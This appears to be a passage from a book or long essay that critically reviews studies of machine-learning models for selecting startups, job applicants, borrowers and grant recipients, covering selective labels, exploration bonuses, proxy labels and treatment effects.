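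### Three technology companies as investors

In *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, Bissoto (2024) argues that models can find major successes as well as avoid failures. Bissoto first considers Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which invest in startups and each released a major machine-learning library in 2015 or 2016. Before 2016, at least one of the three took part in 34 of 2,789 funding rounds for companies that later had an IPO, or 1.2%. From 2016, the figure was 37 of 592, or 6.25%. The three companies did not take part in more rounds overall, so a general increase in their investing doesn't explain the change.

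This is weak evidence about screening with models. Bissoto assumes that the three companies used AI to choose investments, but nothing in the data confirms this. The comparison periods also differ in ways that could produce much of the increase. None of the three had a recorded investment before 2006. The 2,789 earlier rounds, however, seem to go back to 1995, since Bissoto's sample for 1995 to 2015 has 34,902 rounds and about 8% of them led to an IPO. If so, the earlier share includes many rounds that these investors could not have joined, some for companies that went public in the dot-com boom.

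Companies funded after 2016 had less time to go public. Bissoto excludes the last five years of data from the main results for this reason, but the comparison of the three investors depends on those years. The 592 later rounds therefore belong to companies that went public fairly quickly, and large technology companies may be better at getting into such rounds. However, Bissoto reports that the improvement was greater in early rounds, which is evidence against the three investors merely joining companies that were about to list.

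Even taken as reported, the increase did not extend to software companies or startups in categories less than three years old. Bissoto acknowledges that the exception for new categories fits Bonelli's finding about breakthroughs.

Bissoto's tests of actual models are more informative. Bissoto trained the models on funding rounds from 1995 to 2011 and had them make predictions for 2012 to 2015. In early rounds, a random forest's picks reached an IPO nearly four times as often as random picks. Across all rounds, its picks put 55% more money into successful companies than the same number of random picks, and 52% less into failures. But random choice is easy to beat. A model given only a startup's name, including its length and whether it contained an English word, raised the share of correct picks in one type of later round from 18% to 26%, and experienced partners would presumably beat random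 choice too.

Bissoto concludes from these results that the shift away from breakthroughs has more to do with how investors use models than with what models can do. This is plausible, because a firm that trains a model on IPOs is selecting for a different outcome than one that trains it on survival. But an IPO model can beat random choice and still overlook unusual companies, and the tests don't check for this because they don't sort the companies by backward-similarity.

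Bissoto also makes a sound theoretical point, that fewer failures can raise returns even if each success pays less. If an investment succeeds with probability p and then pays R times the stake, the average payoff is pR. For small changes, it stays the same when

dR = −(R/p) × dp.

Bissoto's worked example is wrong, because a 7% chance of 3.57 times the stake returns only a quarter of the money on average, not the intended 25% profit. That profit would require a payoff of 17.9 times the stake (1.25/0.07). If the success rate rose to 8%, the payoff could fall to 15.6 times the stake before the investor was worse off. Fewer failures can therefore offset a moderate drop in the size of the payoff, but they would not offset replacing a 60-fold return with a few sales at 1.5 times the money.

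### Whether the findings conflict

Bonelli finds that adopters invest in startups similar to earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry, whoever funded them. Crumling describes this as similarity to the adopters' own previous investments, which would be hard to reconcile with a move into new states and industries. Under Bonelli's measure, a Californian software investor could enter a new state by backing an Ohio accounting-software company that resembles earlier ones. The same investor could enter health care by backing the clinic-booking service most similar to previous clinic-booking services. The two studies are therefore compatible on where adopters invest and what they invest in.

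Their findings on major successes are harder to reconcile, but both could be true because out-of-network investments are a minority of a typical firm's investments. The invented firm below makes 20% more out-of-network investments and these become more successful, while its larger group of in-network investments becomes slightly less successful.

| | Investments before | Major successes before | Investments after | Major successes after |
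|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-network | 80 | 4.0 (5%) | 76 | 3.0 (4%) |
| Out-of-network | 20 | 0.8 (4%) | 24 | 1.4 (6%) |
| Total | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.5 |

Crumling would find that the firm's best results came from outside its network, and Bonelli would find that the firm had become less likely to fund major successes. Computing backward-similarity for Crumling's out-of-network companies would test whether this happened. If those that went public had familiar businesses in neglected places, the model mainly helped by widening the search. If they had unusual businesses, Bonelli's explanation would need revising.

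Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define success. *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021) compares matched portfolios from data-driven and other firms and finds that adoption tends to increase successful exits. This is compatible with Bonelli's result because most exits are acquisitions, so a firm could easily have more exits and fewer IPOs. In Bissoto's data, 38% of funding rounds were for companies that were later acquired, against 7% for companies that went public.

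These studies mostly concern models that firms built before today's language models existed, and Crumling's data end in 2022. A language model's training text covers many technologies that no startup has yet tried to sell, so it might assess unusual companies better than a model trained only on a startup database. But it would still need a label or an instruction aimed at finding them.

### A bonus for uncertainty

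A fund that backs only familiar companies never finds out how the unusual ones would have done. Employers face the same problem when they choose whom to interview, and Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested a remedy in *Hiring as Exploration*. They used past applications for professional jobs at a large American company to build algorithms that screen résumés. A standard algorithm ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if the company interviewed them. Another added a bonus for applicants whose estimates were uncertain.

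This second approach is called an upper-confidence-bound rule, because it ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate, near the top of the range that the data allow. In its simplest form, applicants belong to separate groups, and the score for a group is

U = p + α/√n,

where p is the share of its past interviewees who were hired, n is the number interviewed and α sets the size of the bonus. When applicants have many overlapping features, a common version replaces 1/√n with √(xᵀV⁻¹x). Here x is the applicant's list of features, and V is a matrix that adds up the features of everyone interviewed so far. The bonus is large when few past interviewees had a similar combination.

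Suppose the company has interviewed 400 graduates of familiar universities and hired 80 of them, or 20%. It has also interviewed 16 people who trained in some other way and hired two, or 12.5%. A standard algorithm ranks the graduates higher. With α = 0.5, the graduates score 0.20 + 0.5/√400 = 0.225 and the others score 0.125 + 0.5/√16 = 0.25, so the company interviews more of the others. If the next 16 include two hires, that group's score falls to 0.125 + 0.5/√32 = 0.213 and the graduates rank higher. If the next 16 include five hires, the group's score rises to 0.307. The standard algorithm would have kept selecting graduates in both cases, so the company would not have found out which case was true.

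Li and colleagues compared the algorithms' choices with those of the company's human screeners. Both algorithms picked applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the screeners picked. About 10% of the people the screeners chose were Black or Hispanic. The standard algorithm reduced that share to 5% or less, while the algorithm with the bonus more than doubled it. The algorithm with the bonus was not instructed to favour any group, but applicants from groups that the company had rarely interviewed tended to get larger bonuses. In a further simulation, where the researchers changed the quality of applicants from some groups over time, this algorithm also detected the changes better.

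The test used historical records, which don't show whether applicants who were never interviewed would have been hired. Li and colleagues had to estimate this from similar applicants and from differences in how lenient the screeners were. Being hired is also only a proxy for job performance, since it depends on the interviewers' opinion and the applicant's decision to accept. An uncertainty bonus helps an algorithm learn about its label, but it doesn't make the label a better measure of the goal.

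The bonus works in the opposite direction to two remedies described earlier. Shrinkage lowers the high scores of applicants with thin records, and the penalty that Yu and colleagues used on language models lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. Someone choosing a single answer to a mathematics question wants it to be right and gains nothing from an interesting failure, but an employer that hires every year can use this year's surprises to choose better next year. A fund can combine the two approaches by first shrinking its estimates, to get a realistic forecast of each company's value, and then adding a bonus for what it would learn.

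The size of the bonus should depend on payoffs as well as on uncertainty about the chance of success. The earlier venture B has a 3% chance of returning 100 times the money invested, and venture A has a 30% chance of returning three times the money. An error of one percentage point in the estimated chance of success changes the expected return by an amount equal to the full investment for B, but by only 3% of the investment for A.

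Investors also learn much more slowly than employers. A company knows within weeks whether an interview led to a hire, but an investor may wait ten years for an exit. If ventures like B succeed 3% of the time, a fund has to back 99 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. At ten investments a year, that would take about a decade, plus the wait for results, and a fund that tried ten and gave up would usually draw the wrong conclusion. A bonus is more practical at the stage where Li and colleagues tested it, when the chooser is only deciding whom to meet. A fund that can back ten companies may be able to interview 100, and it could give 20 of those interviews to founders for whom its model's predictions are uncertain.

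## An algorithm's picks compared with investors' picks

A fund that rejects an imperfect model usually relies on its partners' judgement instead, but partners follow proxies too. Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, admitted, "I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg." Lyonnet and Stern (2025) quote him in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, which compares French investors' choices with an algorithm's. They also cite *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, a survey of 885 venture capitalists by Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016), as evidence that investors often go by gut feeling.

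### Outcomes recorded only for the chosen

It is hard to tell whether a model would choose better than investors do, because investors' records usually contain outcomes only for the companies they backed. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 experienced founders and 100 novices apply to a fund. If the fund backed them all, 20 of the experienced founders and ten of the novices would succeed. Instead, it backs all the experienced founders but only the ten novices who impress it most in person, and four of those novices succeed. In its records, the success rate is 20% for experienced founders and 40% for novices. A model trained on these records, without notes from the meetings, would recommend novices, but only six of the 90 novices the fund turned down, or 7%, would have succeeded.

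Commercial tools can have the same problem. PitchBook's *VC Exit Predictor* (2023) uses the company's database of venture-backed firms to estimate whether and when a startup will exit.

Lyonnet and Stern avoided most of the problem by using French government data that follow companies whether or not they raised venture capital. The national statistical office surveys founders of new businesses about their background, motives and plans, and tax files show the businesses' later revenue. With similar records, the fund in the example could see how all 200 applicants' businesses turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have done with its money.

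Lyonnet and Stern therefore have to assume that venture capital would not have badly damaged the companies that never received it. The companies their algorithm picked had, on average, about €1.06 million more in annual revenue than those that investors backed. The comparison would reverse only if investment had reduced the picked companies' revenue by more than that, which is very unlikely.

### What the algorithm and the investors picked

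The researchers trained their algorithm on 84,583 companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on 37,353 founded in 2010. It used only survey answers an investor could easily get at a first look. Investors had backed 120 of the 2010 companies, so the researchers compared these with the algorithm's top 120.

*Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2022) predicts the logarithm of a company's value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) five years after founding. The study's 2025 version instead predicts the logarithm of revenue at the same age. Revenue ignores costs, so a wholesaler with thin margins can look as good as a software company with the same sales. Neither measure includes the price an investor would pay for a share in the company.

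Lyonnet and Stern did not train the main model in either version to predict exits, because venture investors help to arrange exits. An algorithm trained on them would partly learn which companies investors had liked in the past. The 2025 version includes a separate exit model, mainly for studying how investors decide.

| Companies founded in 2010 | Average log revenue at age five | Share in the top 5% by revenue | Exits |
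|---|---|---|---|
| All 37,353 | 2.43 | 5% | 118 |
| The 120 that investors backed | 2.82 | 15% | 10 |
| The revenue model's top 120 | 6.05 | 60% | 4 |
| The exit model's top 120 | 4.09 | 32% | 10 |

The algorithm's picks averaged €1.34 million in revenue at age five, compared with €283,000 for the investors' picks. Of the algorithm's picks, 91% were still in business, compared with 69% of the investors' picks.

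The logarithm makes the gap look larger than it is. A difference of 3.23 in log revenue corresponds to a ratio of about 25, but the ratio of average revenues is only 4.7. The logarithm also affects how the model ranks companies. Suppose one company is certain to earn €100,000, and another has a 10% chance of earning €10 million and otherwise closes. In thousands of euros, with closed companies counted as zero, the first has a log revenue of 4.6 and the second averages 0.9. The model would rank the first far higher, although the second earns ten times as much on average. Nanda (2025) raises this objection in *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"*, noting that investors look for outliers in actual revenue, not in its logarithm.

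A model trained to predict the top 5% of companies by revenue also beat the investors on that measure, with 57% of its picks reaching that group. This partly answers the objection, but the top 5% is not a very demanding standard for a venture investor. The revenue cutoff is between €322,000, which one company in ten exceeded, and €2.1 million, which one in a hundred exceeded.

The revenue model's picks were also a different kind of company from those that investors backed. They started with an average of 6.7 employees, compared with 2.3 for investors' picks, and 91% of their founders had worked in the same industry before, compared with 52%. Only 5% of the founders had started the company because of a new idea, compared with 39%, and only 1% of the companies were in high-tech industries, compared with 13%. Many were probably sound, conventional businesses that were fairly large when they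 opened. Bonelli found a similar shift towards familiar companies among data-driven firms.

The revenue model did less well on exits, with four among its picks compared with ten among the investors' picks. Lyonnet and Stern reply that exits depend partly on venture backing. This is true, but an investor's ability to arrange an exit is also part of what makes a company worth backing. If a company has a 20% chance of an exit with a leading firm's help and a 5% chance without it, the right forecast depends on who is investing.

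The exit model's picks had ten exits, the same number as the investors' picks, and higher revenue. This is probably the fairest result in the algorithm's favour, though counts of ten are too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Almost all the exits in the data were acquisitions, and the researchers couldn't check what the buyers had paid.

### From revenue to returns

To estimate what investors had missed, Lyonnet and Stern converted revenue into a multiple on invested capital, which is what an investment pays back divided by what it cost:

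multiple = δ × M × y / k.

Here y is the company's revenue at age five, M is the typical ratio of sale price to revenue in its industry, δ is the investor's final share of the company and k is the amount invested. Suppose an investor pays €400,000 for 20% of a company, and later funding rounds reduce that stake by a quarter, to 15%. If the company has revenue of €1 million at age five and companies in its industry sell for three times revenue, the stake is worth €450,000 and the multiple is about 1.1.

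| Portfolio | Imputed multiple | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 venture-backed companies | about 0.70 | |
| Without the half that the model ranked lowest | 0.98 | +40% |
| The model's top 1% of all companies (373) | 2.05 | +193% |
| The model's top 120 | 2.54 | +263% |

The formula for these multiples treats a company without revenue as worthless, so a drug developer with a promising compound and no sales is valued at zero. The formula also uses price ratios from American companies that had an exit, but only four of the revenue model's top 120 companies had one. Lyonnet and Stern checked whether high revenue goes with high valuations, and found that half the companies in the top 1% by revenue were above the 96th percentile by valuation. However, this check has the same selective labels problem, because it covers only venture-backed companies that had an exit, and nobody knows what a buyer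 would have paid for the others.

Actual returns suggest that the formula undervalues investors' picks. The French public investment bank Bpifrance gave the researchers data on 357 venture deals from 2009 to 2014, which returned on average 1.28 times the money invested. If the investors' true multiple was 1.28 and the model's top 1% would have returned 2.05, the improvement would be 60%, not 193%. This comparison is rough, because the bank's deals include later-stage investments and the formula may be wrong about the model's picks too.

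The formula also leaves out the investor's option to put more money into the companies that do well. Nanda points out that this option, and the option to abandon the rest, can make a risky company worth backing. Suppose an investor puts €100,000 into each of ten companies. Eight fail, and two return five times the initial stake, so the first round breaks even. But if the investor sees early which two are working, puts another €1 million into each and triples that money, the portfolio returns €7 million on €3 million invested. An equal-weighted average of the ten initial investments would not include this gain.

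### Price and access

The model's picks are useful to an investor only if the companies' founders would have accepted the investor's money at a reasonable price. Lyonnet and Stern tested the effect of price by varying the deal terms. With typical price ratios, the top 120 lose their advantage only if investors get terms in the worst 8% of French early-stage deals. If the companies would have sold at ratios in the lowest fifth, terms at the 34th percentile, not much worse than average, are enough to remove the advantage. Ordinary businesses with slow growth might well sell at such low ratios.

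The survey doesn't show who wanted venture capital, so the researchers also restricted the algorithm to companies resembling those that investors had backed. When each replacement had to match a venture-backed company's industry and location, the average log revenue of the algorithm's picks fell from 6.05 to 3.90. When the founder also had to report difficulty raising money, the average fell to 3.35, only 0.53 above the investors' average of 2.82. With 120 companies in each group and revenue varying so much within each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The gap is clearer when only industry and location have to match, and the researchers estimate that the algorithm's picks still raise the imputed multiple by 50% in that case.

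Some of the model's picks matched venture-backed companies on industry, growth plans and trouble with finance. Their founders most often named getting outside funding as their main obstacle, and more than half of these companies had a bank loan in the company's name. Some founders may have wanted venture capital and failed to get it, while others may have preferred to borrow and keep their shares.

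Nanda sees a deeper inconsistency in the comparison. Many companies succeeded without venture capital, which is odd if companies need it to succeed. But if they don't need it, the best founders can turn investors down, so the researchers can't assume that investors could have funded any company they chose.

Neither objection applies to the 120 companies that investors backed, since these accepted the money. Within this group the algorithm's ranking still predicted revenue, and dropping the lower-ranked half raised the imputed multiple by 40%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but an investor could act on it by rejecting more companies. The gain is still in revenue-based value, so it could come from dropping companies that needed longer than five years.

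### The proxies investors follow

Lyonnet and Stern trained another model to predict which companies investors would back. Given one backed company and one unbacked company, it rated the backed one higher 77% of the time. With only the founder's age, gender and education, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same three facts were much less useful for predicting revenue.

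To find out whether investors gave particular facts too much weight, the researchers fitted

backed = b₀ + b₁ × (full exit forecast) + b₂ × (simple exit forecast).

The full forecast uses all the available characteristics, while the simple one uses only one or a few, such as gender. If investors weigh gender only as far as it helps to predict exits, the simple forecast adds nothing and b₂ is zero. A positive b₂ means they give it more weight than that. Graduates of elite schools were about three times as likely to get backing as their exit forecasts justified. The ratio was nearly two for founders in Paris and 1.4 for men. The test showed no such excess for age or nationality.

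The investors' signs of quality have some basis. Founders who had started a company before ran 13.0% of the companies in the top 1% by revenue, but only 3.7% of the rest. So about 3.5% of repeat founders reached the top 1%, compared with 0.9% of first-time founders. An investor who remembers the famous repeat founders may forget that most repeat founders did not reach the top 1%, and that first-time founders ran 87% of the companies that did.

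This is regressional Goodhart in a human chooser, who treats a noisy sign as more reliable than it is. But the test can't prove that the extra weight is a mistake. Investors meet the founders and learn things that the survey doesn't record, and graduates of elite schools may be stronger in those respects. Their companies may also have larger exits, which a yes/no label wouldn't show.

### American startups and the stock market

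Diag Davenport's *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022) avoids the question of access by comparing startups with stocks and bonds, which anyone can buy. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), Davenport collected data on 16,054 companies that had attended leading American accelerators and incubators between 2009 and 2016. An algorithm then predicted which venture-backed companies would succeed, meaning they would go public, be bought, or raise a Series C round or later. Davenport recalculated the returns as if the money invested in companies with poor forecasts had gone into stocks or bonds instead.

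About half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that their predicted returns were lower than those of readily available alternatives, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). These investments cost investors ten percentage points of return, or just over $900 million on more than $9 billion invested. If they took half the money, each dollar in them returned about 20 cents less than it would have elsewhere. LeCompte adds, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, that the algorithm learned from 2009–2013 data and made predictions for 2014–2016, and that the gain from switching to the S&P 500 share index is before fees and costs.

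Davenport also found that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds, especially when the startup was weak. The main doubt is about the data. In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) object that PitchBook, Davenport's source, shows current information about companies, not what investors knew when they decided. If the algorithm's inputs included later facts, bad investments would seem more predictable than they were, a problem called look-ahead leakage. Davenport says the algorithm used information from the time of the investment, so the dispute is over whether PitchBook can supply it. The success label also partly reflects other investors' opinions, because it counts raising a Series C round as success.

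### One investor's ratings

A Chicago venture firm gave Jang and Kaplan its records of 8,815 deals from 2015 to 2021, so they could see what the firm knew at the time. The firm analysed 366 of the companies in depth, rated each on its team, market, product and exit prospects, and invested in 114. After removing later-stage deals, the researchers looked up how much venture capital the companies had raised by March 2024.

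| Companies | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Rated, but the firm didn't invest | 60% | 15% | 4% |
| The firm invested | 88% | 32% | 13% |

The firm evidently had some skill. The help it gave companies could explain part of the last row, but it didn't try to improve how they were run, and many of the companies it rated and rejected found other investors. Its help can't explain why those rejected companies did better than the unrated ones, unless they benefited from the firm's analysis.

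When all four ratings were analysed together, the team rating predicted raising at least $1 million, but it did not predict raising $10 million or more, survival or failure. The product rating predicted raising at least $10 million and at least $25 million. The market rating predicted only raising at least $50 million, which very few companies did. Companies with high ratings for both product and market were nearly twice as likely as others to raise $10 million and about three times as likely to raise $25 million.

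Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm gave too much weight to the team, but their results make this less certain. Once they accounted for industry and date, the product rating clearly influenced the firm's decision to invest, while the team rating's influence was no longer statistically significant.

The results are a stronger reason to choose labels carefully. A company's first $1 million comes from other early investors, who also like impressive teams, so the team rating may have predicted those investors' preferences more than the company's prospects. A model trained to predict that first round would learn the same preference and appear accurate. Training it to predict larger rounds would probably help.

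Even a label based on larger rounds can miss a large part of the firm's returns. By the end of 2022, its 26 investments in companies that had raised at least $10 million were worth 4.1 times their cost on average, against 2.5 times for the 63 in companies that had raised less, so the amount raised was a useful proxy. But one of those 63 companies raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. A label of "raised at least $10 million" would count it as a failure. If all the stakes had been equal, that company alone would account for about a quarter of the total value of the 89 investments, and without it the average multiple across all of them would fall from 3.0 to 2.2.

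It also matters which investors a model has beaten. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, studied more than 100,000 professionals at American venture firms and found that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of investment profits. Some of that concentration must be luck, since heavy-tailed returns would produce a few big winners even among equally skilled investors. But if some of it reflects skill or better access to deals, a model could beat the average investor and still make a top firm's choices worse. Such a firm could test the model on its past deals, using only what the firm knew at the time, to see whether the model would have rejected the few investments that made most of the firm's money.

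## Loans and grants: the firms likely to do well and the firms the money helps most

A funder could forecast every applicant's results perfectly and still give its money to firms that gain little from it. Suppose firm A will earn 1,000 a month without a loan and 1,020 with it, while firm B will earn 300 without it and 450 with it. A perfect forecast of earnings with the loan ranks A first. But the loan adds 150 to B's monthly earnings and only 20 to A's, so a development bank that wants to raise incomes should lend to B.

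Let Y(1) be what an applicant earns with the money, Y(0) what it earns without it, and x everything the funder knows about it beforehand. A model trained on the results of funded firms estimates E[Y(1) | x], but the bank needs the treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]. An investor, by contrast, collects a share of the earnings whether or not the money caused them. A tenth share would bring in 102 from A and 45 from B, though A's owner will want a higher price for that share.

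Let Y(1) be a firm's outcome with funding and Y(0) its outcome without it. The treatment effect τ is the difference between them, so Y(1) = τ + Y(0). If a funder ranks firms by Y(1) as a measure of τ, the error in that measure is Y(0), and better forecasting can't reduce it. If Y(0) is uncorrelated with τ and its standard deviation is three times as large, the correlation between Y(1) and τ is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The ranking can even favour firms that gain less than average from the money, if firms that would do well without it gain much less than the others.

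A firm either receives a loan or doesn't, so nobody can observe the loan's effect, τ, on a single firm. But if a lottery decides who gets the money, researchers can estimate the average effect for each group of similar firms by comparing the firms that received it with those that didn't.

### Larger loans in Egypt

Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023), in *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, ran such a lottery with the Alexandria Business Association, a non-profit lender with over 400,000 borrowers. Borrowers who repaid a loan could normally get a new one at most 50% larger. Loan officers nominated clients they thought could handle much larger loans, and a committee approved 1,004 of them, all of whom had repaid at least three loans. The lottery decided whether each borrower could have a loan four times the size of the previous one or twice the size. The experiment therefore compares a very large increase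 with a moderate one, and doesn't show what happens to firms that get no loan.

Before the lottery, the borrowers rated how much they agreed with 50 statements about themselves. They also took short tests of memory, reasoning and financial knowledge, and answered questions about risk. The researchers surveyed the businesses about 20 and 30 months after the loans. The larger offer raised monthly profits by an estimated 9% on average, but the standard error was 7 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

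To check whether this average combined gains for some borrowers with losses for others, Bryan and colleagues split the borrowers at random into two halves. They trained a model on the first half to predict how much a borrower gains from the larger offer, then used it to sort the second half into quarters by predicted gain. This meant that they tested the model on borrowers whose results they had not used to train it. Within each quarter, they compared the profits of borrowers who had drawn the larger offer with the profits of those who had drawn the smaller one. The two groups were comparable because a lottery had decided who got which offer. The researchers repeated the procedure with 100 different splits and took the median results.

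Among the quarter of borrowers with the highest predicted gains, the larger offer raised profits by 55% of the average in the smaller-offer group. Among the quarter with the lowest, it reduced them by 52%. Both standard errors exceed 20 percentage points, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The loss is relative to similar borrowers with the smaller offer, not to the borrowers' own starting profits.

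Bryan and colleagues also checked whether the predicted gains were the right size. When the model predicted that one borrower would gain 100 Egyptian pounds more than another, the actual difference was about 85 pounds on average. This shows that the predictions weren't wildly exaggerated, but a model can pass this test and still be wrong about most individual firms. They take the result as a sign that the model predicts very well.

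The questions about personality and thinking provided the useful information. With only the data a lender might routinely collect, such as profits, sector, age and education, the model found no significant differences in who gained. Adding those data to the personality answers made the predictions worse, because the model couldn't fully separate signal from noise. Borrowers in the lowest quarter were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later". The researchers suggest that these borrowers were overoptimistic, and that a large loan let them take risks that a smaller one would have ruled out. The borrowers' answers fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't observe the risks they took.

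The borrowers with the highest predicted gains from a larger loan had the weakest profit growth when they drew the smaller offer and the strongest when they drew the larger one. Success with a small loan was therefore a misleading sign of who would make the best use of a big one. A good forecast of Y(1), profits with the larger loan, would have identified the right borrowers, but the lender's records mostly covered Y(0), profits with a smaller one. Fewer than 1% of its clients had loans above about $1,000, and four times the typical previous loan in the study was about $2,300.

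The loan officers' judgement pointed the wrong way too. Researchers had asked them about 293 of the borrowers before the lottery. The officers thought the larger loan would make default more likely for 28% of the borrowers in the lowest quarter and 46% of those in the highest. In the event every borrower repaid, although only 63% of those with the larger offer made every payment on time, compared with 76% of the others. (Borrowers in Egypt can go to prison for not repaying, so lenders elsewhere may have more defaults.)

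Officers had good reason to think about default, because they lost their incentive pay, which was most of their income, if their clients' repayment rate fell below 97%. When the researchers asked which borrowers would increase their revenue more with the larger loan, the same officers named 38% of the highest quarter and 24% of the lowest. This difference is in the right direction but only marginally significant. As in the hospital programme, the choice of what to predict mattered. The association has since based officers' pay on the profitability of their whole portfolio.

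The surveyors had told borrowers that their answers to the personality questions wouldn't affect the loan decision. If a lender did use the answers to decide, a reckless borrower could claim to be careful. Bryan and colleagues leave open how much that would weaken the predictions.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

The Egyptian lender judged borrowers by the wrong outcome. Even the intended outcome can be very hard to predict, as McKenzie and Sansone found in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, a study of YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for new and growing businesses. Its first year drew 23,844 applicants. Those who passed the first stage and a training course could submit a full business plan, and judges spent 30 to 45 minutes scoring each of the 4,517 plans. The competition then gave 1,200 winners grants averaging almost $50,000. It chose 480 of them for their high scores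 and the other 720 by lottery from the remaining semi-finalists.

Three years later, researchers recorded whether each business was operating, how many people it employed, and its sales and profits. McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with simple models and with three machine-learning methods that could use 566 facts about each applicant. One simple model, based on earlier work by Fafchamps and Woodruff, used facts such as age, gender, sector and ability. McKenzie and Sansone trained each model on four-fifths of the firms and tested it on the rest. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grant itself changes a firm's results.

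The table's figures for jobs and profits are squared correlations between forecast and result, so a useless forecast scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. Every forecast except the first also takes into account whether the business already existed.

| Basis of the forecast | Survival, non-winners (share correct) | Jobs, non-winners | Profits, non-winners | Profits, winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
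| Judges' overall score | 58.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| A short reasoning test | 67.1% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Fafchamps and Woodruff's model | 67.1% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Best machine-learning result | 66.2% | 10.6% | 13.1% | 1.3% |

Sales were no easier to predict. The best squared correlation was about 13% for non-winners and under 4% for winners. Among winners, higher-scoring firms employed somewhat more people, but they had also received larger grants, and the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for grant size.

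The judges gave non-winners scores ranging from 2 to 73 out of 100, so they weren't choosing among near-identical plans. One component of the score, the applicant's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, but combining it with the other components obscured this. The simple models' results may be slightly overstated, because the reasoning test came from surveys carried out after the competition, and the questions about happiness and optimism seem to have come from them too. McKenzie and Sansone assume that such traits are stable, but a founder whose business is going well may answer more cheerfully.

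Even forecasts this weak might help an investor. An investor who took an equal share of profits in the top-ranked tenth of the non-winners would have earned about three or four times as much as by choosing at random if the ranking came from the reasoning test, Fafchamps and Woodruff's model or the machine-learning models. Using the judges' scores, the investor would have earned about twice as much as by choosing at random. Among the winners, though, the judges' picks earned slightly less than random ones. Each figure is based on about 20 firms, and the margins of error overlap.

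A funder that wanted to make a difference would ask judges to find the firms that would benefit most from a grant, but the competition told them to look for firms likely to succeed. McKenzie's earlier analysis of the lottery found that grants raised survival, jobs, sales and profits, but after three years the effect didn't vary significantly with the judges' score, so the score was not a good guide to which firms would benefit most.

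The survival figures also show how a forecast of success can mislead such a funder. Among non-winners, businesses run by women were about 15 percentage points less likely to be operating after three years than otherwise similar businesses run by men. Among winners there was almost no difference, and 94% of all winners' businesses were operating. A model trained on the non-winners would give women lower scores, yet the grant seems to have improved survival more for women's businesses than for men's. This comparison is rough because some winners were chosen for their scores. The pattern also doesn't fully extend to profits, since women who won still earned less than men.

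### Helping those in greatest need

The applicants who gain most from a charitable funder's money may not be those it most wants to help. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues studied this in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), using a programme in rural Kenya run by the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. The programme gave poor households $1,000 each with no conditions, about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. A lottery decided which villages received the money.

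The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households to predict how much it would consume per person without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They compared the half of households that would be poorest without help with the half that would gain most. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest gains, but the money raised consumption 64% more in the half with the largest gains. Larger households tended to gain more, as did those headed by middle-aged adults.

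Which half to help depends on how much more a given gain is worth to a poorer household, and data cannot settle that. Suppose one person lives on 100 a month and would gain 20, while another lives on 200 and would gain 50. A funder that counts every unit equally would help the second person. So would a funder that values consumption by its logarithm, because ln(250/200) = 0.22 is more than ln(120/100) = 0.18. A funder that values consumption y at −1/y, which gives still more weight to the poor, would help the first person, whose gain is worth 0.0017 compared with 0.0010 for the second.

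On the Kenyan averages, a funder who values consumption logarithmically would be close to indifferent between the poorest half of households and the half with the largest gains. A unit of consumption is worth about 1.8 times as much to someone who has 45% less, which roughly cancels the 64% larger effect. When Haushofer and colleagues let a hypothetical planner pick any households rather than a whole half, the planner chose at least as many from the half with the largest gains as from the poorest half, across a conventional range of values. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

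The answer also depends on what the funder measures. The poorer households gained more on an index of food security. The researchers attribute this partly to the index, which behaves like a per-person measure and so understates gains in large households. These comparisons also leave out benefits to neighbours, which were large in this programme. A funder of businesses has to worry about harm to neighbours instead, because a shop that grows with a loan may be taking customers from the shop next door.

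### When a forecast of the outcome is enough

One objection to ranking applicants by treatment effect is that effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes. Suppose a funder has n past applicants, half of one type and half of another, and a lottery gave money to half of each. If results have a standard deviation of σ within every group, the standard error of the difference in average outcome between the types is 2σ/√n. For the difference in treatment effect it is 4σ/√n, because the funder has to compare four averages instead of two. Detecting a difference in effects therefore takes four times as many applicants as detecting a difference of the same size in outcomes. If the types differ only a quarter as much in their effects as in their outcomes, it takes 64 times as many.

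The Egyptian experiment had about 125 borrowers in each quarter of the half used for testing, which is why its estimates were so imprecise. A venture fund that backs ten companies a year could not run a similar experiment. Its records of past investments won't help much either, because the fund chose those companies for reasons that probably also affected their performance.

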